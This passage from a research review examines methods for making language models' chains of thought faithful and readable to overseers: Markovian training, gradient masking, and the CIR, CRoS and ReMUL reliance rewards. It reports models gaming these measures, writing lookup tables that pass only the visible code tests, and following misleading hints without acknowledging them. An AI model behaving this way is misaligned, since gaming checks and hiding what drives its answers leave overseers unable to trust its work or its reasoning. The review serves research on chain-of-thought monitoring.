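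Viteri and colleagues call the second term an important innovation, but it did not help on every benchmark. A version labelled "NoReward", which appears to leave the term out, scored lower than the full version on arithmetic (81.0% vs. 98.0%) and MMLU (46.6% vs. 55.5%), but higher on GSM8K (62.2% vs. 57.1%).

A third part of the training objective is a KL penalty, which discourages private codes by growing as the model's chains become less like those the untrained model would write. Viteri and colleagues explain this in terms of message length. A chain takes a longer message to send if the untrained model gives it a low probability, and so does an answer if the trained model gives it a low probability after reading the chain. Training favors chains that keep both messages short, and a chain of invented symbols would take a very long message to send.

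In the main version of the algorithm, the baseline chain doesn't affect the rescaled rewards, even though it is part of the reward formula. The model writes several chains for one question, and the program rescales their rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. All these chains share one baseline, so subtracting it shifts every reward by the same amount, and the rescaling removes the shift. Two chains with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5 get rescaled rewards of +1 and −1 whatever the baseline is. The untrained copy still influences training through the KL penalty.

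### The same training with the question in view

In an early version of the paper, Viteri and colleagues considered a comparison with a model that could still see the question, but left it out of scope, partly because of the computing it required. The current version includes a matched variant, which gets the same kind of training but sees both the question and the chain when it answers. Comparing the two models is the cleanest available way to separate the effect of writing better chains from the effect of having to rely on them, since both models learn to write useful chains but only one must answer from the chain alone.

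These accuracies are for Llama 3.1 8B. The arithmetic questions are sums of fifteen numbers, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and SVAMP contains short word problems.

| Dataset | Before training | Trained with question hidden | Trained with question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
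| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but nearly all of that comes from MMLU, where the gap is 13.2 points, and GSM8K, where it is 6.2. On the other three datasets, the difference is well within the margin of error.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from how well each training run went. Viteri and colleagues also tried other training algorithms with the question hidden. One reached 62.8% on MMLU, and another, which trains only on the chains with the highest rewards, reached 61.6% on GSM8K, too close to 63.3% to tell apart. On a task of continuing Wikipedia articles, the model that could see the original text predicted the continuation worse than the one that couldn't, with an average log-likelihood of −2.900 against −2.564. Extra information can't make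 the best possible prediction worse, so that difference must come from something in the training.

The scores before training are very low. Mehrafarin and colleagues got 84.6% from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with ordinary chains, and both models did much worse than that even after training. The limit on the length of the chain is probably a large part of the reason. In one problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and the model has to find the difference. The untrained model was still setting up the equation 10x = 120 when its chain ended. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted 12 from 120 and reached 108. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit.

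The method also didn't work equally well for every model. Qwen3-4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the fifteen-number sums that Llama had almost mastered.

### Damaging the chain

To test whether Markovian training makes a model depend more on its chain, Viteri and colleagues damaged the chains of both models. They deleted characters, replaced characters at random or cut off part of the text, then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On the Wikipedia task, it fell between 0.46 and 0.93 nats more for the Markovian model than for the matched variant, depending on the type of damage. A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and a fall of 0.93 nats reduces a probability to 39% of what it was. The damage generally affected the Markovian model more on the question sets too, but on arithmetic it affected the matched variant more.

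Viteri and colleagues conclude that the Markovian model relies more on its chain than the matched variant does. However, in their test the matched variant received the question along with the damaged chain, while the Markovian model received only the damaged chain.

The difference matters because hiding the question would make almost any model fragile. Model B from the earlier example ignores its own steps, so damaging them has no effect as long as it can see the question. If the question is hidden, B can answer only from the chain, and the same damage will make its answers much worse, even without retraining. Some of the Markovian model's extra fragility must therefore come from the missing question, but we can't tell from the published comparison how much.

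A crossed test would give each model both views:

| | Question hidden in the test | Question visible in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with question hidden | Reported | Not reported |
| Trained with question visible | Not reported | Reported |

The paper's appendices contain no crossed test, in which the Markovian model would see the question and the matched variant would not. If the Markovian model were still more fragile than the variant when both could see the question, that would mean training had changed how it answers. If the variant became just as fragile once the question was hidden, the reported difference would mostly reflect the test conditions.

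An earlier version came close to one. It measured the effect of damage on the same model with and without the question and took the difference. With *q*, *t* and *y* for the question, the chain and the correct answer, and *t*\* for the damaged chain, the measure is:

[ln p(*y* | *t*) − ln p(*y* | *t*\*)] − [ln p(*y* | *q*, *t*) − ln p(*y* | *q*, *t*\*)]

If damaging the chain does 1.2 nats of harm with the question hidden and 0.4 with it visible, the measure is 0.8. This measure rose during training, which Viteri and colleagues took as confirmation that the model was coming to depend more on its chains. But a high value means that the damage does much less harm when the question is visible, so the model can apparently use the question to recover. Reporting the second bracket alone, the harm with the question visible, for both the Markovian model and the matched variant would have supplied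 the missing comparison.

The arithmetic result fits the idea that the test conditions matter. A chain that adds fifteen numbers one at a time contains all fifteen, so removing the question loses almost no information, and the Markovian model is no longer at a disadvantage. This could explain why the gap disappears on arithmetic, but not why the matched variant became the more fragile of the two. Viteri and colleagues describe the pattern as task-specific.

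The matched variant may also be an unusual baseline. If it keeps the second gradient term, it is trained directly to predict the correct answer with the question in view, which an ordinary policy gradient doesn't do. It might then use the direct path more than a typical reasoning model does, which would exaggerate the contrast.

Even a perfect version of this test could show only that the model needs readable text, not that its answer follows what the text states. Random damage to the characters doesn't imply any particular new answer, so we can't check whether the model's answer changes to match.

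### Needing the last line

Markovian training ensures that the answer comes from the chain as a whole, but it doesn't ensure that the steps matter. A model could work out 80 while reading the question, write suitable steps and finish with "The answer is 80." Once the question was removed, it would only need to copy the last line. The direct path would then lead from the question to the end of the chain instead of to the answer, and the steps would still have no effect on the answer.

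The trained models do state their answers in their chains. In a sample chain from the arithmetic task, Llama starts with "1 + 47 = 48", reaches "683 + 78 = 761", and then writes "The answer is 761." On the same task, cutting the last tenth of Mistral 7B's chain began to do significant harm fairly early in training. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the model learns to put crucial steps or conclusions there. In this task, the most crucial of these would be the total.

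Their reply to the worry about copying is that a model can't solve a hard problem while reading the question. It has to work out the answer as it writes the chain, so it uses the steps even if the answer stage needs only the result. This is convincing for the long sums, where Llama scored 1% before training, but much less so for MMLU, because DeepSeek-R1's answers to many of those questions could be read from its hidden states before it wrote anything. When a model already has its answer, the method trains it to include that answer in the chain, but not the reasoning behind it.

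Removing the question does stop a model from using it to correct errors in the chain. In another printed chain, Mistral writes 609 + 95 = 694 instead of 704, and so reaches a total of 814 instead of 824. A model given the question could add up the numbers again and answer 824, but a model given only the chain will probably answer 814 unless it corrects the error.

A stricter design would make each step depend only on the step before it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) state this condition for models that drive cars. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a decision such as yielding, and then outputs a path for the car. If the condition held, changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would have to produce a right turn. Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to optimise for this directly,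 so they reward consistency between the steps instead. They acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent steps without using them to choose its path.

### Chains that other models can read

Training a model to pass everything through a short text encourages it to compress, and the result might be a code that only that model can use. Viteri and colleagues checked for this by giving the chains to other models. On GSM8K, they gave Llama's chains to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. On the Wikipedia task, they gave Mistral's chains to Llama. As training went on, the chains became more useful to the other models as well as to the one that wrote them.

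GPT-2 is the most informative model to test, because it is too weak to decode anything sophisticated. If it predicts the answer better after reading a chain, ordinary words or numbers in the chain must be helping, which is good evidence that the chains aren't mainly written in a private code.

This is weaker evidence that the reasoning is readable. When a chain ends with the answer, GPT-2 can benefit by copying the last number without following any of the steps. Deleting the answer first, as Yu and colleagues do for their sufficiency score, would make this a better test. The transfer results also can't rule out that a chain contains hidden information as well as readable text. Ruling that out would require checking whether Llama gains more from its own chains than an equally capable model gains from them.

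An example from the Wikipedia task shows how a chain can help every reader without containing any reasoning. The passage was about the town of Boones Mill in Virginia and broke off after "According to the United States Census Bureau, the town has". The trained model's chain copied sentences from the passage and reached its token limit at exactly those words. Any language model could easily predict the real continuation, about the town's total area, from there. The untrained model wrote about scenic views and was cut off mid-sentence while discussing the economy, which made the continuation look out of place. The trained chain earned a positive reward for copying the text and stopping at the right point.

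Viteri and colleagues didn't test whether people can predict the answers from the chains. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggest running this test and using people's success as an additional reward.

### Sufficient, not faithful

Viteri and colleagues concede that their method makes the chain sufficient for the answer but does not make it faithful to how the model reached that answer. They chose this goal because they knew of no definition of full faithfulness precise enough to train on.

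A remark in the question could bias the chain without appearing in it, as with Turpin and colleagues' biasing features, and the model could then take its answer from the biased chain. Removing the question at the answer stage can't prevent this, because the chain is already biased by then.

The guarantee also lasts only while the question stays hidden. If a developer trained a model this way and then let it see the question when answering in ordinary use, the model could again answer directly from the question, and only habit would keep it relying on its chain. Hiding the question could be awkward in a conversation, because the chain would have to hold everything the model needs to remember. Viteri and colleagues describe how this could work but haven't tried it.

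### Blocking the direct path only during the update

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed a softer approach that leaves normal use unchanged. Their models write chains and answers with the question in view and earn ordinary rewards for them. The only difference comes when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. They tried four versions:

- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the program recalculates their probabilities.
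- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but ignores the prompt-to-answer attention when working out the adjustment, so training can't directly strengthen it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens of the chain contribute to the adjustment.
- FACT disturbs the network's representation of the prompt in the direction that hurts performance most, and trains the model to do well anyway.

Only the first two target the direct path, and they don't close it completely. Information from the question can still reach the answer through the chain's hidden states, as it can with the masks in Jia and colleagues' measurements. Viteri and colleagues avoid this by having the model read the chain afresh, without the question.

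The update mask has another drawback. It trains the network under conditions that differ from those in which the model wrote its answer, and the gradient mask is meant to fix this. CoT Gradient also leaves the network's output unchanged. For each layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W, it uses:

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

The mask m is 1 at the chain's tokens and 0 everywhere else, and b is a constant the layer adds. The term sg(W) has the same values as W, but the program treats it as fixed when calculating how to adjust W. Y is therefore the same as usual, but only the chain's tokens affect how W changes. CoT Gradient can bias what the model learns, but the effect isn't confined to the chain, because the model uses the same weights to process the question and the answer.

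### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

Jia and colleagues first trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12." The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model that always followed it would score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. With ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near that figure. The model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its chains rarely contained the hint's value.

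All four methods made the value appear much more often. CoT Gradient also did much better than the others on problems with wrong hints, so it seems to have made the model use the hint less as well as reveal it more often.

A chain counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hint's value anywhere. When the hint is right, correct working gives the same number, so a chain can count as a mention without referring to the professor. Part of the increase in mentions could therefore come from chains stating their results more often.

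A second test is more informative. Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the chain, for example by doubling it, and measured how far each change shifted the model's answer probabilities. They combined the two shifts into one score:

(shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

If changing the chain causes a shift of 0.3 and changing the prompt causes one of 0.1, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the prompt has more influence than the chain. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, while both masks and CoT Gradient kept it near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently.

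This comparison avoids the main weakness of the Markovian comparison because every model could see both the prompt and the chain during the test. It is the best evidence in either paper that changing what a model can learn from during training also changes what it relies on afterwards. However, the ordinarily trained model seldom wrote the hint's value, so there may have been few chains in which to change it, and those chains may not have been typical.

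### Code that only passes the visible tests

In another experiment, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It could pass them without repairing anything, by writing a lookup table that lists the expected output for each test. Under all the methods, the models soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became common. One printed prompt told the models not to use such a table, but all four models shown used one.

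After ordinary training, the chains almost never revealed the table. The same was true after training with the gradient mask, even though the mask had worked on the arithmetic problems. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT all made the chains reveal the table much more often, and CoT Gradient did so most consistently. The pattern was the same with Gemma3-12B. These results come from a rule that searched the chains for lookup code. When another language model judged the chains instead, nearly all of them revealed the table after CoT Gradient training.

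"Disclosure" here mostly means that a draft of the table appears in the chain. In one example, the model trained with CoT Gradient writes that the code doesn't handle certain unusual inputs, then gives a "corrected version" that is just a table of the test cases. The chain contains no admission of cheating. The draft would help an overseer a lot if they read only the chain, but an overseer who also read the final program would find the same table there. A harder test would use a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer.

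### Mathematics without hints in training

In the last experiment, Jia and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to a situation absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient, because the two masks don't work with the efficient attention software that long chains require, and the masks' computation grows with the square of the text's length.

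CoT Gradient didn't lower accuracy on problems without hints. During ordinary training, the share of wrong-hint-following answers whose chains showed the hint's influence fell. With CoT Gradient, that share levelled off at around 90% on the looser measure, and the share whose chains explicitly acknowledged the hint stayed stable.

The gradient measures of dependence on the chain also improved, but this is unsurprising because the method trains only through the chain's tokens. Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests. They didn't change the hint's value inside the chains in this experiment, so it provides less direct evidence that the model uses its chain than the arithmetic experiment did.

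Both models followed the wrong hints about equally often, but an overseer would find it easier to see when the model trained with CoT Gradient had been misled.

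## Rewarding reliance on the chain

Instead of hiding the question, some researchers leave it visible throughout and pay the model extra when its chain of thought passes some test of reliance. The reward for each attempt is then:

reward = correctness + weight × reliance score

Training will strengthen anything that raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with using the reasoning.

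### CIR and SR as rewards

Yu and colleagues tried each of their two scores as the added term. CIR comes from cutting the chain short, and SR comes from an outside verifier. To save compute, they cut each chain at only ten points.

Both scores rose, and rewarding one generally raised the other. Final accuracy was about the same as with answer-only training. One run with the CIR reward seemed to finish slightly lower, but three more with different random seeds showed no lasting difference. The rewarded models did learn more slowly at first. The chains contained more concrete steps and calculations, in less varied language. On tasks where the starting model got almost nothing right, neither reward reliably helped accuracy.

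A chain that copies the question can pass SR, so Yu and colleagues also scored the chains with SR−, a stricter version that first removes paraphrases of the question. SR− rose as well, which means copying can't explain the whole gain.

Some of the example chains in the paper are less reassuring. One task asks for the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model trained with CIR fills two lists with numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, shows no calculation, and answers 557, which is in neither list. The model trained with SR counts ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because the two counts are equal.

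Both chains could still score well. Nobody would guess 557 from the question, so its probability likely stays near zero until the last line, which makes CIR high. In the other chain, the program deletes the −1, and the verifier may well answer 10 both times, which counts as a match. Yu and colleagues also give the bonus for wrong answers. At the weight they preferred, a wrong answer whose chain passes SR gets the same reward as a right answer whose chain fails it.

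### How a score can rise without more use of the reasoning

A model can raise its CIR by stating its result later. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.30 until the chain states the result and 0.98 afterwards. If the result comes halfway through, five of the ten cuts fall before it, and the average loss of probability is 5 × 0.68 / 10 = 0.34. If the model states the result only in the last line, all ten cuts fall before it and the score doubles to 0.68. This wouldn't help model B from the earlier example, which ignores its chain. But a model that copies its answer from the last line could double its score without using the earlier steps any more than before. Leaving out the checks that usually follow a result also raises the score, because the result then comes nearer the end of the chain.

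*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Gemma-3-4B with several reliance rewards and found signs of this. With a CIR reward, the model's chains averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 after answer-only training. A judge model rated 31% of the steps as informative, down from 52%, and only 30% of the chains as explicitly deriving their answers.

They also tested an early-answering reward, which is the share of points at which cutting the chain short changes the model's answer. This reward can favour guessing over reasoning. If a chain makes the answer clear halfway through, cuts at 0%, 20% and 40% may change the answer, but cuts at 60% and 80% won't, so the score is at most 0.6. If the chain contains nothing relevant to the answer and the model guesses among four options, each new guess has a three in four chance of differing from the original, so the average score is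 0.75. Only correct attempts earned the bonus in these experiments, but a correct guess could still earn it.

Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that guessing also explains what happened with CIR. That seems wrong, because an answer with a probability of 0.25 after every cut and after the full chain has a CIR of zero. To score well on CIR, the model has to become more confident at some point, preferably late.

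Rewarding a model for following inserted mistakes also made it correct itself less often. After this training, 12% of chains contained a self-correction, compared with 18% after answer-only training. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80% after answer-only training. The model may really have come to depend more on its chain, because a model that doesn't check its steps will follow a wrong one. But it would then also be worse at reasoning.

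SR doesn't measure reliance at all, so even model B could earn the full bonus.

### Shuffling instead of cutting

Cutting a chain removes information and inserting a mistake adds some. Yu, Chen and colleagues wanted a test that did neither, so their reward, CRoS, changes only the order of the lines. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question several times, writing a chain each time.
2. For each chain, a program makes two shuffled copies, each with at least 35% of the pairs of lines in reversed order where possible. It leaves out chains with fewer than four lines.
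3. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the question with the original chain, then with each shuffled one, and gives the probability of the model's answer each time.
4. The program ranks the correct attempts by how far shuffling lowers that probability, and pays a bonus according to rank.

With ℓ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the score is:

F = ℓ(original chain) − average ℓ(shuffled chains)

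If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original chain, and 0.6 and 0.4 after the two shuffled chains, F is about 0.61. If five attempts at a question are correct, their bonuses are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. A correct attempt earns at least 0.7, so the bonus can never make a wrong answer more rewarding than a correct one.

One drawback of ranking is that the gap between the highest and lowest bonus is always 0.6, even if the chains' scores are almost identical and their order depends on the random outcome of the two shuffles. Without ranking, though, CRoS did worse than answer-only training.

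The researchers inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the chain to show that CRoS is less sensitive to content. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the inserted-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and CRoS only from 0.07 to 0.12. But these scores are on different scales, and in relative terms CRoS changed by about 70%, compared with 50% for the inserted-mistakes score.

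### Whose reliance does CRoS measure?

The frozen copy, not the model in training, reads the shuffled chains. Models A and B write identical chains, so CRoS would give them identical scores, although only A takes its answer from what it writes. Like SR, CRoS measures how the text affects a particular reader. The main difference is that the reader in CRoS also sees the question.

At the start of training, the reader and the model are the same network, so the score describes how the model itself responds to shuffling. Training then changes the model but not the reader. The trained model could learn to reach the answer without using the chain, while still writing chains whose order matters to the frozen copy. But because the reader is frozen, the trained model can't raise its score by changing how it reacts to damaged chains.

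Some ways of writing can make order matter more without improving the reasoning. If a chain contains several candidate answers and only their position shows which one is final, shuffling will confuse the reader. Shuffling does much less harm to a chain that says "The answer is 80", as with the finished chains in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A CRoS reward could therefore discourage clearly labeled answers. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, because 74% of the chains from the CRoS-trained model explicitly derived their answers.

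### Unseen puzzles and misleading hints

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained models on two kinds of puzzle, one about family and work relationships and one about filling in a number grid, then tested them on five other kinds. They also added wrong hints to questions the models had answered correctly, and measured how often the chain acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

| Reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks (500 questions) | Accuracy on unseen tasks (2,500 questions) | Hints acknowledged |
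|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0% | 35.9% | 20.2% |
| Answer-only | 41.8% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.7% |
| With early answering | 34.2% | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| With inserted mistakes | 43.0% | 41.9% | 16.1% |
| With SR | 43.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| With CRoS | 46.8% | 44.9% | 34.0% |

The paper's main accuracy figures come from the smaller test, where CRoS is 5 points ahead of answer-only training. In the larger test, which appears only in an appendix, the lead is 1.3 points and could easily be due to chance. SR is second in the smaller test but falls behind answer-only training in the larger one. CRoS's lead is firmer when the larger test's results are averaged over five difficulty levels, at 40.2% against 38.5%. CRoS also beats answer-only training on a 12-billion-parameter model, by 3 points on average. These results suggest that CRoS at least doesn't harm accuracy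 and may improve it a little.

The effect on hints is much larger. The paper's strongest baseline, 20.2%, is the untrained model's score, which answer-only training lowered slightly. Under a stricter rule that searches for an explicit mention of the hint's source, CRoS scored 26.0% and answer-only training 13.3%.

The researchers reason that a model that relies more on its chain is more likely to write down what influenced it, but one of their examples suggests the relationship is more complicated. Asked for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, the CRoS-trained model correctly calculates 0.234375. It then notes that the metadata in the prompt suggests 0.24609375, and gives that as its answer. An overseer can see from the chain that the answer came from the hint rather than the calculation, but the sentence about the metadata may or may not have played a part in producing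 that answer.

CRoS also made the model easier to mislead. The model's sycophancy score, which appears to be the rate at which it switched to the hinted answer, was 21.8%, compared with 13.9% after answer-only training. If 66% of those switches go unacknowledged, the model follows a wrong hint without saying so on about 14% of questions. The figure for answer-only training is about 11%. These figures are rough because they multiply averages over different hints and tasks. Still, an overseer would see a larger share of the model's mistakes after CRoS, but would miss at least as many as after answer-only training.

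The CRoS-trained model also declined fewer unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that it makes up an answer while reasoning and then repeats it in its reply, which they think may be an inherent drawback of relying on the chain. That is plausible, but a general tendency to go along with the prompt could produce the same behaviour. They could test whether the trained model relies more on its chains by swapping them between questions, as Li and colleagues did with images, and comparing the results before and after CRoS training.

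### Do CIR rewards lower accuracy?

The two teams disagree about what a CIR reward does to accuracy, and the second team's results also vary with the training tasks.

| Model and training tasks | Test tasks | Answer-only | With CIR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ReasoningGym puzzles | Same kinds | – | No lasting difference |
| Gemma-3-4B, relationships and number grids | Same kinds | 34.5% | 32.5% |
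| Gemma-3-4B, relationships and number grids | Five unseen kinds | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, number grids only | Five unseen kinds | 39.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, five kinds of game | Five unseen kinds | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The teams broadly agree that performance drops only slightly on familiar tasks. The large drop appears on unseen tasks, and only after one of the three training mixtures. A model that has learned to write short, uninformative chains might still solve the puzzles it practised on but struggle with unfamiliar tasks, where its chains give it little help. Training on number grids alone also ran for 200 steps instead of 300, which may have left less time for the chains to deteriorate.

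The starting point probably matters too. Yu and colleagues worked with models whose chains could shrink to a placeholder. A placeholder chain has a CIR close to zero, and a model can hardly raise it without writing something useful. Gemma already wrote about 1,300 tokens per chain before training, and it raised its CIR by removing text.

Part of the loss came from how the bonus was applied. When Yu, Chen and colleagues gave CIR the same ranking and weight as CRoS, its accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 39.4%. Averaged over all difficulty levels, it still trailed answer-only training, at 34.1% against 38.0%. Because the result depends on both the score and how the bonus is applied, the 34.2% figure shouldn't be generalized to all CIR rewards.

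### Depending on having a chain

Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation. The reward was 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct one, and 1.3 for a correct one that would have changed if the model's reasoning had been cut short. Unlike CRoS, this bonus depends on the model's own response to a truncated chain.

The bonus made little difference. The macro-F1 score, which weights speaking and staying silent equally, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the accuracy reward alone, and 0.500 and 0.549 with two versions of the bonus. Reliance on content, measured against filler as before, didn't improve either. The gap was 12.6 percentage points before training and 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 in three runs with the bonus.

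Their explanation is that a model can come to depend on having a chain without depending on its content. If this model stays silent after a full chain but defaults to speaking after a damaged one, it earns the bonus whenever silence was correct, whatever the chain contained. Training could therefore raise the reward by strengthening the default, without changing how the model uses its reasons.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from the bonus. The gap averaged 8.4 points in the runs with the bonus and 2.9 in the runs with the accuracy reward alone. The bonus might have preserved some reliance that ordinary training would have removed, but three runs of each are too few to tell. The training signal was also weak. In the original set-up, all the attempts at a question earned the same reward in about 15 out of 16 groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Mendi and Bent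 later made the signal much stronger without improving the quality of the decisions, but they don't report how that affected reliance.

They recommend rewards that control for content. One could reward only decisions that change more under a cut than under filler, which would remove the incentive to depend on the format. CRoS partly meets this need because shuffling keeps all the text, but it tests the frozen reader's response instead of the model's own.

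### Chains that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReMUL, a method that bases the reward on several readers of the chain. A "speaker" model writes a chain and an answer. Each of three "listener" models then gets the question and continues the chain from three points, after the first 25%, 50% and 75%. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, for a maximum of nine.

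Sivakumaran and colleagues define a faithful chain as one that leads a listener to the speaker's conclusion. This report would call such a chain informative. Model B could earn all nine points. A speaker could also earn points by announcing its answer in the opening lines or, because the listeners can see the question, by choosing the answer they would have given anyway.

Unlike the CRoS experiments, these experiments included tests in which the trained model's own chains were damaged. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning questions. The last two columns are scores based on those of Lanham and colleagues. Higher values mean that the model needs more of its chain or is more affected by inserted mistakes.

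| Reward | Accuracy | Hints mentioned | Cutting the chain | Inserting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| ReMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

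Rewarding listener agreement raised both reliance scores. This suggests that the speaker wasn't just announcing its answer early, since cutting the chain would then have mattered less. A clear opening may give a listener the method needed to finish the problem, but not yet an answer that the speaker could state at once. The chains also became slightly shorter on most tasks and contained fewer phrases such as "Wait". The gains are modest. One of the four sets has only 120 questions, so an increase of two or three points in hint mentions there means three answers at most.

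The last row clearly shows a model doing better on a test without gaining the property the test is meant to measure. Rewarding the model for mentioning hints raised mentions by about 13 points, while both reliance scores and accuracy fell.

Adding the listener and correctness rewards together barely improved either listener agreement or correctness. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, but the weights they used may partly explain the result. A correct answer earned three points and full agreement earned nine, so a wrong answer that every listener shared scored three times as high as a right one that no listener reached. CRoS instead uses reliance only to distinguish between correct attempts.

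ReMUL instead trains on listener agreement first and then fine-tunes the model on correct answers, leaving the text of the chain out of the loss. This recovered the lost accuracy, but it may have weakened the link between chain and answer. During fine-tuning, the model has both the question and the chain as input, so when the chain points to a wrong answer, the model learns to give the correct one despite the chain. On all four sets of questions, both reliance scores were lower after the fine-tuning than before it, though on average they stayed above those of the untrained model.
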